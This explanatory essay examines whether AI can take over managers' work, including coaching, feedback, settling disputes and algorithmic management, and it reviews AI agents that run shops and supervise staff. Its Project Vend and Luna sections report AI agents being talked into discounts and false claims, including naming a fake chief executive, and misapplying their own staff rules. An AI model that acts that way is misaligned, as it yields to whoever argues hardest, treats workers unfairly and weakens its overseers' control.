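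They also estimate that the average boss adds 1.75 times as much output as the average worker produces. This figure is less certain because, as in the store studies, there is no team without a boss to compare with. The researchers instead assume that a boss at the 10th percentile adds as much output as a worker at the 90th percentile produces. If weak bosses add less than that, the estimate for the average boss is too high.

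These supervisors did little hiring or assigning of tasks, so their influence came mainly from teaching and motivating workers. Workers changed bosses several times a year, which makes it possible to distinguish the two effects. Suppose a worker handles 10 transactions an hour under an average boss and 11 under a good one, and then returns to an average one. Her output drops back to 10 immediately if the good boss only motivated her, but stays at 11 if he taught her a lasting skill.

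In a 2012 draft, Lazear and colleagues concluded that bosses mainly teach. They counted as teaching whatever part of a boss's effect remained after the worker changed bosses, which was 67%. But only 18% of that teaching was left after six months. In a 2014 revision that used a different method, they found that 35% of a boss's particular effect remained after six months and 26% after a year. The worker in the example would be at 10.35 and then 10.26. By the 2014 revision they had dropped the claim about teaching, because they had no evidence of why the effect lasted or faded.

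A skill can lose its value when products change, and a work habit that began as motivation can last. The method also measures only differences between bosses, so it misses whatever they all teach equally well. Still, most of a good boss's extra effect was gone within six months, so a company that removed its best supervisors would probably notice fairly soon. The gains from good managers in Minni's study lasted much longer, perhaps because the benefits of moving to a better job last longer than those of being taught by a boss.

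Team size matters too, though less than one might expect. In a 2013 revision, Lazear and colleagues model the benefit that each worker gets from a boss as:

benefit per worker = quality of the boss / N^θ

Here N is the number of people in the team. If a boss's time works like a lecture, θ is 0 and extra listeners don't reduce what each person gets. If it works like private tutoring, θ is 1 and doubling the team halves what each person gets. The estimate is 0.3, so going from 9 people to 18 would reduce each worker's benefit by only 19%. This is encouraging for companies that want each boss to manage more people. But the workers studied all did the same task, which makes it easier to teach them as a group, and a team of specialists might need more tutoring.

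### Colleagues can teach too

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested whether salespeople could learn from one another. The 653 agents in their experiment sold television, phone and internet services to people who called in. Software distributed the calls at random, yet agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th.

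For four weeks in 2017, each agent had a randomly assigned partner. Some pairs met to discuss their hardest calls and write down each other's advice, and could meet again over a free lunch. Other pairs earned rewards for raising their joint sales, some had both the meetings and the rewards, and a control group had partners but no meetings or rewards.

| | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Sales 20 weeks after the experiment |
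|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% higher | 18% to 21% higher |
| Rewards | 13% higher | No clear difference |
| Both | About the same as with meetings alone | 18% to 21% higher |

The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports a gain of more than 15% from the meetings. People seem to have tried harder only while the rewards lasted, whereas the meetings taught them something. The test resembles watching what happens after a change of boss, but it is cleaner because the researchers randomly assigned agents to treatments.

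The agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed their advice would help, but many had not asked for it. One blamed an "intimidation factor". AI could help, since people may find it easier to ask a basic question when no colleague will hear it. This advantage may disappear if they think their manager can read their questions.

Another experiment suggests that offering help is not enough. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* followed 591 new hires at a US sales company in 2019. In some training classes, a random half of the newcomers got a mentor whether they wanted one or not. In others, only volunteers could get one. The mentors were experienced agents who met their newcomer for half an hour a week over four weeks.

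Compulsory mentoring raised daily revenue by 19% over the first two months, and about 45% of the effect lasted through the first six months. Voluntary mentoring had no effect. The weakest sellers had the most to gain but were the least likely to volunteer. This pattern explains about a third of the gap between the two versions. The researchers suspect that people also took the programme more seriously when it was compulsory.

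An AI coach that employees can open whenever they like is voluntary, so it may do least for the people who need it most, unless someone with authority makes practice part of their job. Cost is not a strong reason to replace human mentors in a job like this. The compulsory programme cost about $760 for each person mentored, and the 127 people with mentors brought in an extra $536,000 over six months.

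### Feedback from the next desk

Gallup's figures link weekly feedback to engagement, but they rely on what employees remember. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) counted the actual feedback among software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues must review important code before it goes live.

Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others had members in another building or city. Engineers on teams that sat together received more comments on their code, and most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed. From this change, the researchers estimate that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. The lost comments were disproportionately helpful ones. Having teammates in a building ten minutes' walk away reduced feedback as much as having them several states away.

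People seem to have learned from the feedback. After the company called its staff back to the office for three days a week, engineers whose teams sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug, compared with those on scattered teams. Young and recently hired engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together still wrote better code once everyone was working from home.

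But experienced engineers, who gave the most feedback, wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues. Dorsey and Botha's player-coaches would face this trade-off every day. AI could ease it by commenting on every program within minutes, wherever the engineer sits. It might catch most of the bugs, but it is less certain that it would also get people talking. Engineers who sat together asked more follow-up questions and sought advice from more colleagues, and a remote company such as Block would have to encourage that in another way.

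### An AI assistant for support agents

Some of the best evidence that AI can teach people at work comes from 2020 and 2021, when a software company gradually gave its customer support agents an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that, among 5,172 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour.

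The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, resolving about 30% more issues. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents hardly gained, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The assistant's occasional outages show how much the agents had learned from it, just as a change of boss shows how much workers learned from the old one. During outages, agents were still more productive than before they first used the assistant. The gains were largest for those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. Customers also asked to speak to a supervisor less often, so the assistant probably saved supervisors some time.

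Some AI tools help skilled workers more than novices, as in an experiment with 40 sales agents described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The review concludes that the effect depends on both the task and how a company builds AI into the work.

At the software company, the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on what the best agents did. The best agents also came to follow its suggestions more closely, even though their conversations got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, future versions of the system may be worse at solving new problems.

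### Does the skill remain without the AI?

More recent experiments took the AI away on purpose, with mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some people practised fraction problems with AI and others without it. Those with AI did better during practice, but once they had to work alone, they solved 71% of the last three problems, a smaller share than the people who had never had help. They also seemed more likely to skip problems, though that difference could be due to chance.

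*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Participants kept part of their gain in a follow-up exercise without AI. Those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never used it, but they still lagged behind the more educated participants.

How much people rely on the AI may explain some of the disagreement. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking for help. People who could not ask for help improved their score by 1.95 between the first and last rounds. The improvement was 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap and people asked more often. The evidence is weak, because even the largest gap, between no help and cheap help, is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But it fits the idea that people learn less when they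 can get an answer before trying to find one.

In the survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of software developers said that AI had brought them significant learning benefits, and the same share named loss of skill as a problem. Three of the developers interviewed started by handing unfamiliar tasks straight to AI but later decided to learn the basics first.

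AI can also coach people without doing the task for them. *CANINE* (2026) tested a robot guide dog that taught ten visually impaired people how to walk with it, and they kept the skills for at least two weeks. When the same people then had a lesson from a human expert, seven preferred the expert, who could correct their posture and answer questions as they walked. Two preferred the robot, partly for the privacy.

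None of these experiments put an AI coach in a manager's place at work, and all were too short to show how people develop over several years. Together with the support agents' results, they suggest that AI can teach a well-defined skill if the learner still does enough of the work.

### Judgment and sponsorship

Some judgment can be put into words. Managers at the online retailer ask senior engineers to give reasons for the changes they suggest, and AI can explain its own suggestions in as much detail as a junior engineer wants. It could also play a difficult customer for a trainee to practise on. But the insurer's trainee needs to know what her own company will accept, and to see what happens after her manager pays a doubtful claim. AI can't show her how he reached the decision if nobody records it. If AI makes the decision instead, she sees only AI's judgment, which is still one of its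 weaker points.

Sponsorship depends less on ability. The mentors in the sales experiment had no authority over anyone, so the higher sales don't show that they helped people's careers. AI could suggest candidates for a job, including quiet people a manager has overlooked. But a sponsor also vouches for an untested candidate, much as the regional sales manager did for her direct report, and AI has no comparable stake in the outcome.

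### Where would future senior staff learn?

If AI does the junior work and the remaining managers have larger teams, a company may eventually run short of people who can do the senior work. Suppose a firm has 100 senior specialists, and five leave each year. It hires 20 juniors a year, and after five years a quarter of them are good enough to replace those five. Then AI takes over most of the junior work, and the firm hires only eight juniors a year.

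The number of senior specialists holds steady for five years, because the earlier recruits are still coming through. After that, only two people a year are ready for promotion. Ten years after the cut, the firm still has about 86 senior specialists, but the number is falling towards 40. If the firm starts recruiting more people once the shortage is obvious, they will take another five years to train.

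AI could also shrink the problem by helping more recruits become good enough. If half did instead of a quarter, the number would settle at 80. The firm may also need fewer senior specialists, just as a company with wider spans needs fewer managers. But wider spans make each promotion a bigger step. With a span of 10, a promoted supervisor goes from having 10 front-line staff below her to having 100, while with a span of 20 she goes from 20 to 400 and has had less chance to practise on something in between.

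Even people who keep their jobs can get less practice as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who have to take over when AI fails. They lose skill if the company leaves the task to AI, and the more reliable the AI is, the more the company has to involve them on purpose. For example, if a claims handler sees 40 claims a week and AI fails on one in five, she works out eight a week herself. If it fails on one in a hundred, she works out about 20 a year. In the model, keeping a less skilled worker involved lowers output now but builds their skill for later.

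Some evidence suggests that companies are already hiring fewer beginners, but AI may not be the main cause. Emanuel and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that generative AI reduces demand for junior staff, but they estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Young people did worse only in jobs that can be done from home. That gap appeared before generative AI spread, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for each occupation's exposure to AI. However, their data end in 2024, and AI can do far more junior work now.

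The online retailer responded to remote work by hiring older engineers while its offices were closed, and went back to hiring younger ones when the offices reopened. Any one company can hire experienced people in this way, but someone must have trained them first. The retailer's own engineers were more likely to leave for better jobs if they had trained on teams that sat together, which gives each company a reason to leave the training to its competitors.

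Companies may also find it harder to tell which juniors are learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite contests. This is probably because the contests select people on what they can do without AI, which favours those who use it to practise more over those who use it to avoid practising. Two programmers can hand in equally good work with AI when only one of them could have done it alone. A manager who works beside them may know which one, but a manager with 40 people probably won't. To find out, that manager would have to set aside time for them to work without AI, and they would get less done during that time.

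## Can AI settle disputes and hold authority over people?

A manager who makes people practise without AI needs the authority to insist, because somebody waiting for their work will object. Dorsey and Botha do not say who would have that authority when two directly responsible individuals want the same engineers.

Suppose Priya needs two engineers to stop merchants from leaving, and Tom wants the same two to repair the fraud checks. In an ordinary company, their manager would probably talk to each of them alone first. Priya admits she could wait three weeks for the second engineer, though she has told her team she won't give way. Tom admits one engineer would do if he could ask the other a few questions. The manager can then give each of them one engineer for three weeks and present the plan as her own idea, so neither has to back down in public. If they still refuse, she can impose it.

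### Managers are not judges

A judge has no stake in the case and will probably never see the parties again, but Priya and Tom's manager may like one of them better, needs both of their projects to succeed, and will have to work with them tomorrow. *Managers Handling Disputes* (Karambayya and Brett, 1988) adds that managers can reward or punish the people in a dispute, and can use this power to encourage a settlement.

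To see how people use this position, Karambayya and Brett ran simulated disputes with 69 MBA students. They recorded what the students playing the manager did, what kind of settlement followed and, in the version published in 1989, whether the process and the result seemed fair. When the manager mediated, disputes tended to end in compromise and people tended to feel fairly treated. But the students didn't have to keep working together afterwards, so the simulation can't show how a settlement affects people who do.

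Some disputes don't need to be settled. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict*, pooled earlier studies and found that teams with more conflict performed worse, whether they disagreed about the work or disliked one another. Both correlations were slightly stronger than -0.2, so each kind of conflict accounted for about 5% of the variance in performance. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) pooled 116 studies in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*. Personal conflict was again associated with worse performance, as was conflict over who should do what. Disagreement about the content of the work was almost unrelated to performance on average, and it looked more useful in teams where it didn't turn personal.

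These are correlations, and teams that are failing for other reasons may also argue more. If the pattern is right, a manager should let two engineers argue about a design and step in when they stop listening to each other. Software that counted disagreements in the company's messages would miss that distinction, but a language model reading the messages might catch it.

### AI as a mediator

AI is good at finding words that people on both sides can accept. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system on small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the likely winner. Members criticised it and the system revised it. More than 5,700 people took part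 across the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and often moved closer to one another's views.

A 56% preference is a modest lead. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write a good statement. They were not professional mediators, but few managers are.

Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) studied more ordinary disputes in *Robots in the Middle*. They wrote 50 dispute scenarios and asked language models and people what a mediator should do next. Blind evaluators rated the models' choice of intervention at least as good as the human choice in 62% of cases, and the wording of the models' messages at least as good in 84%. So the models of 2024 were better at phrasing a message than at deciding what kind of message to send. Neither study involved colleagues in a real dispute at work.

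Agreeing on a draft also doesn't fully settle a dispute. Priya and Tom could both sign a statement that merchants and fraud checks matter equally, and they would still have only two engineers to share. Their manager could find a third engineer, postpone one of the projects or ask Priya's boss to accept a later date. An AI system can propose any of these, but it can carry them out only if the company has given it the power to reassign people.

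Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Priya and Tom could each tell the system in private how long they can wait, and it could look for a plan that suits both without revealing either answer. Some people might trust it more than a manager who has lunch with Tom every week, provided the company keeps their answers from their bosses. But anyone who knows how the system works has a reason to exaggerate. If Priya says she can't wait a single day, the system has no evidence beyond her claim, while a manager may remember that she said the same thing last time.

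This kind of memory also makes people more willing to give way. Tom may agree to wait now because he expects the manager to take his side next time, and he can hold her to it. A company could have its AI system record such favours, but Tom would also have to believe that next year's version of the system would return them.

### Software that already gives orders

Software has directed people for years without mediating disputes. Ride-hailing companies depend on algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) examines Uber's drivers in the United States. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride offered by the app, usually without knowing the destination. Passengers rated them afterwards, and Uber could remove drivers whose average fell too low. One system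 allocated the tasks, monitored the work and set the incentives, which are three of the jobs that any organisation has to get done. It handled exceptions much less well, and drivers who complained about a fare or a rating often received standard replies from support staff.

Warehouses can measure work just as closely. Lecher's *How Amazon Automatically Tracks and Fires Warehouse Workers for "Productivity"* (2019) describes documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. The system recorded how fast each person worked and how long they spent away from their task. It could produce warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said that supervisors could override it. Both companies applied these systems to jobs made up of short, similar tasks that a computer can count. A manager would learn much less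 from such counts about how well Priya or Tom is doing.

Milder forms are now common in offices too. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from scheduling work to punishing poor performance. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had tools of each type.

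| | Tools that instruct workers | Tools that monitor them | Tools that evaluate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures include software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools use no AI, so they don't show that nine in ten American firms use AI to manage people. Firms were also more cautious where the stakes were higher. Across all six countries, 23% had tools that reward good performance, but only 14% had tools that penalise bad performance.

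According to the OECD, 60% of the managers who used these tools thought their own decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. A third also said they now needed more social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts, which suggests that the software had taken over other parts of their job. Yet nearly two-thirds reported at least one worry. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision, while 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic and 27% thought it didn't protect workers' health well enough.

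Managers were describing tools that give them more control, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how the tools affect the workers they manage. The same survey alarmed trade unions. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of workers were satisfied with what their employer told them about such systems or felt able to influence their use. The Finnish researchers found that employers could avoid the harm to workers by explaining how they used the software, but that too few did.

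### Which decisions people accept from software

Researchers who study fairness at work distinguish between the result of a decision and how it was made. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) examines how decisions are made. Participants were told that either an algorithm or a person had made the same decision about staff, such as who deserved a promotion. They considered the algorithm's decision less fair because they thought it had reduced an employee to numbers and ignored the circumstances. The result held in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and in one experiment with 1,654 people inside an organisation.

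But workers at two warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba preferred the software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment at the first warehouse. A random half of the workers got their lists of products to collect from a machine, and the others got theirs from a person. The same rule determined who got which list in both groups. Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the process much fairer and worked 16% to 18% faster.

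The type of decision probably explains the difference. *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Lee, 2018) found that people thought software was as fair as a manager at scheduling and assigning work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Assigning a warehouse picking list doesn't require considering the worker's circumstances, and a manager might save the easy lists for friends. In an evaluation, circumstances can matter a great deal. Someone whose sales fell because she spent a month training a new colleague wants the evaluator to know that.

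All of these experiments measured whether people thought a decision was fair, not whether it was. Opinions may also have changed since, because a language model can ask an employee why her sales have fallen, which the algorithms people imagined in 2020 couldn't do.

### An AI boss for an AI shopkeeper

Since 2025, a few companies have put language models in charge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices that an AI agent called Claudius ran with the help of Andon Labs, a research startup. In the first phase, Claudius lost money because customers kept talking it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set weekly targets and had to approve financial decisions.

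The shop started to make money under Cash, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts would have. On some nights the two agents exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages until morning.

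Anthropic's explanation is that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large amount of onions months in advance, neither agent realised that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts until a human colleague told them. A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one misses, and a company that replaced both a clerk and her supervisor with copies of one model would lose that benefit.

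A fixed procedure and a clear division of labour helped more than a superior did. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers, and gave a separate agent, with its own tools, the job of making T-shirts and other merchandise. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem similarly had well-defined pieces of work and a reliable way to check them.

Claudius and Cash ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably refuse more requests. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI managers more systematically, on 20 simulated workflows. Managers built on GPT-5 struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly in the same workflow.

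### An AI boss for people

Andon Labs has since let agents direct human staff. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the employees, whom it manages through messages, a phone line and security cameras. A similar agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

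In August, Luna became the first AI boss known to have dismissed an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the person had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, a limit that someone late that often would reach after about four shifts. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. It gave informal warnings and arranged extra training for months, until people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

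Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. He worries about later models, which developers increasingly train to pursue goals ruthlessly.

Luna had little authority over its staff in the meantime. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) describes how the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was in the shop. A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He didn't mind the dismissal, since the person had been unreliable, but it bothered him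 that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable.

One disobedient employee proves little, but an older experiment also found that people obeyed a robot less than a human. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had either a small robot or a person tell participants to rename computer files by hand, and urge them to continue when they wanted to stop. After 80 minutes, 86% of those instructed by the human were still working, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. Only 27 people took part, and a modern language model is far more persuasive than that robot was. Still, nearly half of the robot's group obeyed it, even though the task was pointless and they were free to stop.

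The business results have been poor. Luna's shop had not made a profit by August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats the headline from a September visit, "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". Mona's café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to an Associated Press story cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that spending was for setup, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes, though nothing on the menu used tomatoes. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

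A new boutique can lose money under any manager, so the losses don't show how well these agents manage people. Their forgetting is more relevant. Andon Labs attributes Mona's repeat orders to old information dropping out of the text the model can process at once, and Luna's loss of the handbook seems to have the same cause. A better memory system might fix this, and the next employee who is late three times might then get a formal warning.

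### Are software bosses fairer?

People who favour software bosses expect them to apply the same rules to everybody, have no favourites and be available at any hour. Human managers do poorly at all three. HR Dive reports on three studies suggesting that managers who are short of time stop paying attention to fairness. A company that has just cut layers of management may therefore be comparing its software with an overstretched manager with 25 direct reports.

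Amazon's system was probably consistent, because it issued warnings by applying a fixed rule to each person's numbers. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can take an excuse into account, but its decisions then depend on what is in its memory and how the employee puts the case. Luna, for example, overlooked lateness that its own rules didn't allow. It is hard for one system to be both consistent and flexible, and human managers face the same trade-off.

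AI's availability is an advantage for feedback. An employee of the technology newsletter Platformer tried a version of Claude that stood in for the editor. Only about 30% of its suggestions were useful, but they came so quickly that the employee still thought them worth having. It did less well in the staff chat, where it misread the mood. Availability matters more when staff can't act without the boss. Two researchers from a Boston hospital visited Luna's shop in June and wanted to buy two mugs, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the shop's employee to take payment, so the purchase took about two weeks of emails.

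The claim about favourites is the weakest of the three. Software has no friends among the staff, which may be why Alibaba's workers trusted it with the picking lists. But Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. With so few employees, the gap could reflect experience or chance rather than bias against women, but an employer still has to check. In the OECD survey, managers in the United States commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

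Agents that are eager to please may also favour whoever argues hardest. During a vote on a name for Claudius's boss, one Anthropic employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. The staff were testing it for fun, but if an agent assigned shifts, an employee who learned what to say could get the better ones, leaving quieter colleagues worse off than under a manager who knew them all.

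### Who stands behind the decision

Luna's authority came from Andon Labs. The company legally employs everyone in the shop, guarantees their pay and would have overruled a dismissal it considered illegal or unethical. Luna itself recommended that a human tell the employee in person. Anthropic kept a similar power over its shop and used it to remove the false chief executive.

A company could give an AI system the same authority over Priya and Tom by announcing that the system's decision on the engineers is final. This might work well because the system could choose in a minute, much like the project manager who ended the fight over two software designs by picking one. When only two engineers' time for three weeks is at stake, a quick decision may be more useful than a perfect one, and a wrong one would be easy to reverse.

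A dismissal or a bad evaluation is different, because the person affected will want to argue with somebody who can change the result and who has something to lose by getting it wrong. Some workers also have a legal right to that. People at Andon Labs were able to look closely at the one dismissal in the shop's first months. A company with 10,000 front-line staff that dismisses 3% of them a year would have 300 such cases. If a fair review takes two days, because the reviewer has to hear the employee's side and has never worked with them, the reviews would take 600 working days a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. The company could afford this, but the reviewers would know each employee only from the records, and the software that recommended the dismissal would have selected which records they saw first.

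## Are management layers disappearing, and is AI the cause?

If AI were already doing much of managers' work, companies would need fewer managers. But official US figures show that the number of managers grew quickly until 2023 and has barely changed since. Many companies have cut layers of management, but companies were doing that decades before today's AI tools existed, and they now have several reasons besides AI to do it.

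### How many managers are there?

One official count comes from a survey of employers. The table compares its figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.

| | May 2019 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 146.9 million | 155.5 million | +6% |
| All management jobs | 8.1 million | 11.1 million | +38% |
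| General and operations managers | 2.4 million | 3.5 million | +46% |
| Sales managers | 403,000 | 637,000 | +58% |
| Marketing managers | 264,000 | 395,000 | +50% |

Managers held 5.5% of all jobs in 2019 and 7.2% in 2025, so the number of other employees per manager fell from about 17 to 13. One would expect that number to rise if companies were removing managers.

The real increase is probably smaller. For the 2025 estimates, the Bureau used a model to fill in data for workplaces that had not replied or been surveyed, so comparisons with earlier years are rough. It also combined three years of replies, going back to November 2022, so recent cuts would show up slowly. The government's household survey points to slower growth. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table from that survey, lists 13.9 million full-time employees in management occupations in 2019 and 15.6 million in 2025, a rise of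 12%.

The household survey also shows that growth stopped after 2023. The number of full-time managers rose from 13.9 million in 2021 to 15.8 million in 2023, then slipped to 15.5 million in 2024. Including part-time and self-employed managers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 20.9 million in 2023, 20.7 million in 2024 and 20.9 million in 2025. The bureau's latest monthly figure covers a broader group that also includes accountants and other business specialists. This group made up 19.5% of everyone in work in October 2026, compared with an average of 19.0% in 2025.

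The growth stopped about a year after generative AI became widely available with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But companies had added about 910,000 full-time managers a year between 2021 and 2023, compared with 356,000 a year between 2010 and 2019. A pause after such a hiring boom would not be surprising.

It isn't clear that there are fewer managers than one would have expected without AI. If their number had kept growing at its 2010 to 2019 pace, there would have been 16.1 million full-time managers in 2025, half a million more than there were. But 2010 was a low point after a recession. At the average pace of 2000 to 2019, there would have been 15.2 million, about 375,000 fewer than there were.

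All these figures also measure middle management poorly. "Management occupations" include both chief executives and people who run a single restaurant, but leave out many first-line supervisors. For example, the Bureau groups 812,210 supervisors of construction and extraction workers with the workers they supervise. Some people counted as managers, such as marketing managers, may manage nobody. The figures also don't show who reports to whom, so they can't show how many layers companies have.

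### What companies and employees report

Private surveys give more support to the idea that companies are flattening. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* reported in July 2025 that Gusto, a payroll company, had analyzed 8,500 small businesses and found nearly six individual contributors for every manager, up from a little over three in 2019.

That is a large change, but AI is unlikely to have started it. Restaurants, hotels and other service businesses were the first to cut back, and Gusto's economist Nich Tremper says they needed to save on labour after wages and interest rates rose sharply. Many dismissed nobody, and when a manager left, another took over the team. Gusto also found that workers were more productive in industries with more managers, though those industries may differ in many other ways.

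Larger companies report cuts too. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers. The share of companies that did so may differ, because a large employer can account for many of the answers. The figure also doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs, or why. Goldman describes the trend as still far from mainstream, with the biggest changes at companies that already had advanced digital systems.

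*How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders in which 38% expected AI to lead to fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. Leaders can act on such expectations before AI can do the work, so a survey like this may help predict layoffs, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the people who lose their jobs.

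### Did Gartner's forecast come true?

The research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle management posts.

If those organisations were of typical size, and nobody else hired the managers they let go, the cuts would remove at least 10% of all middle managers (20% × 50%). Official US figures show a much smaller fall, of about 1% in the number of full-time managers between 2023 and 2025. But they don't rule out the forecast, since the organisations might be small, growth in other management jobs might hide the losses, and annual figures for 2026 aren't out yet.

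None of these surveys or official counts shows that the forecast came true. Korn Ferry's survey found many companies cutting management layers, but a company that cut one manager in twenty would count as much as one that cut half. Testing the forecast properly would require asking a representative sample of organisations how many middle managers they had before and after adopting AI, and which cuts AI made possible.

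### Other reasons to cut layers

Companies were removing management layers well before they had AI. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Rajan and Wulf studied more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. In that time, more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from the heads of divisions. A company that removes a layer today may be continuing this trend.

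Flattening at the top did not reduce the total number of managers. The number of full-time managers in the United States rose by more than half between 2000 and 2025. Companies can remove layers between the chief executive and the divisions while the divisions hire more managers, which is one reason reports of disappearing layers can be accurate even when the official count is rising.

The recent cuts have at least three other possible causes. Companies hired more managers than usual after the pandemic, and some may have found that they didn't need them all. Higher interest rates made borrowing more expensive and gave companies a reason to reduce costs. Companies are also spending enormous sums on AI itself and have to fund that spending somehow. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether AI was replacing managers' work and that the cuts looked more like a way to save money.

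AI could cause layoffs without doing any of the managers' work. Suppose a company dismisses 500 managers to help pay for new data centres. The chief executive could truthfully tell investors that the company is cutting management because of AI, but somebody would still have to coach the staff and settle their disputes. If AI had taken over the work, the remaining managers should have no more to do than before.

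### What happened to job advertisements after ChatGPT

Comparing companies over the same period is a better way to separate these causes. In *Skill Deprioritization*, the study of hiring at 1,820 listed US companies, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues classed 966 companies as highly exposed to generative AI because their industries advertised many jobs that language models could affect. The other 854 were less exposed. The researchers then compared how the two groups' job advertisements changed between the 12 months before ChatGPT's release and the 12 months after.

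This design, known as difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. For example, if higher interest rates reduced hiring by 10% at all companies, and hiring at exposed companies fell by 30% in total, only the additional 20 percentage points would count as an effect of ChatGPT.

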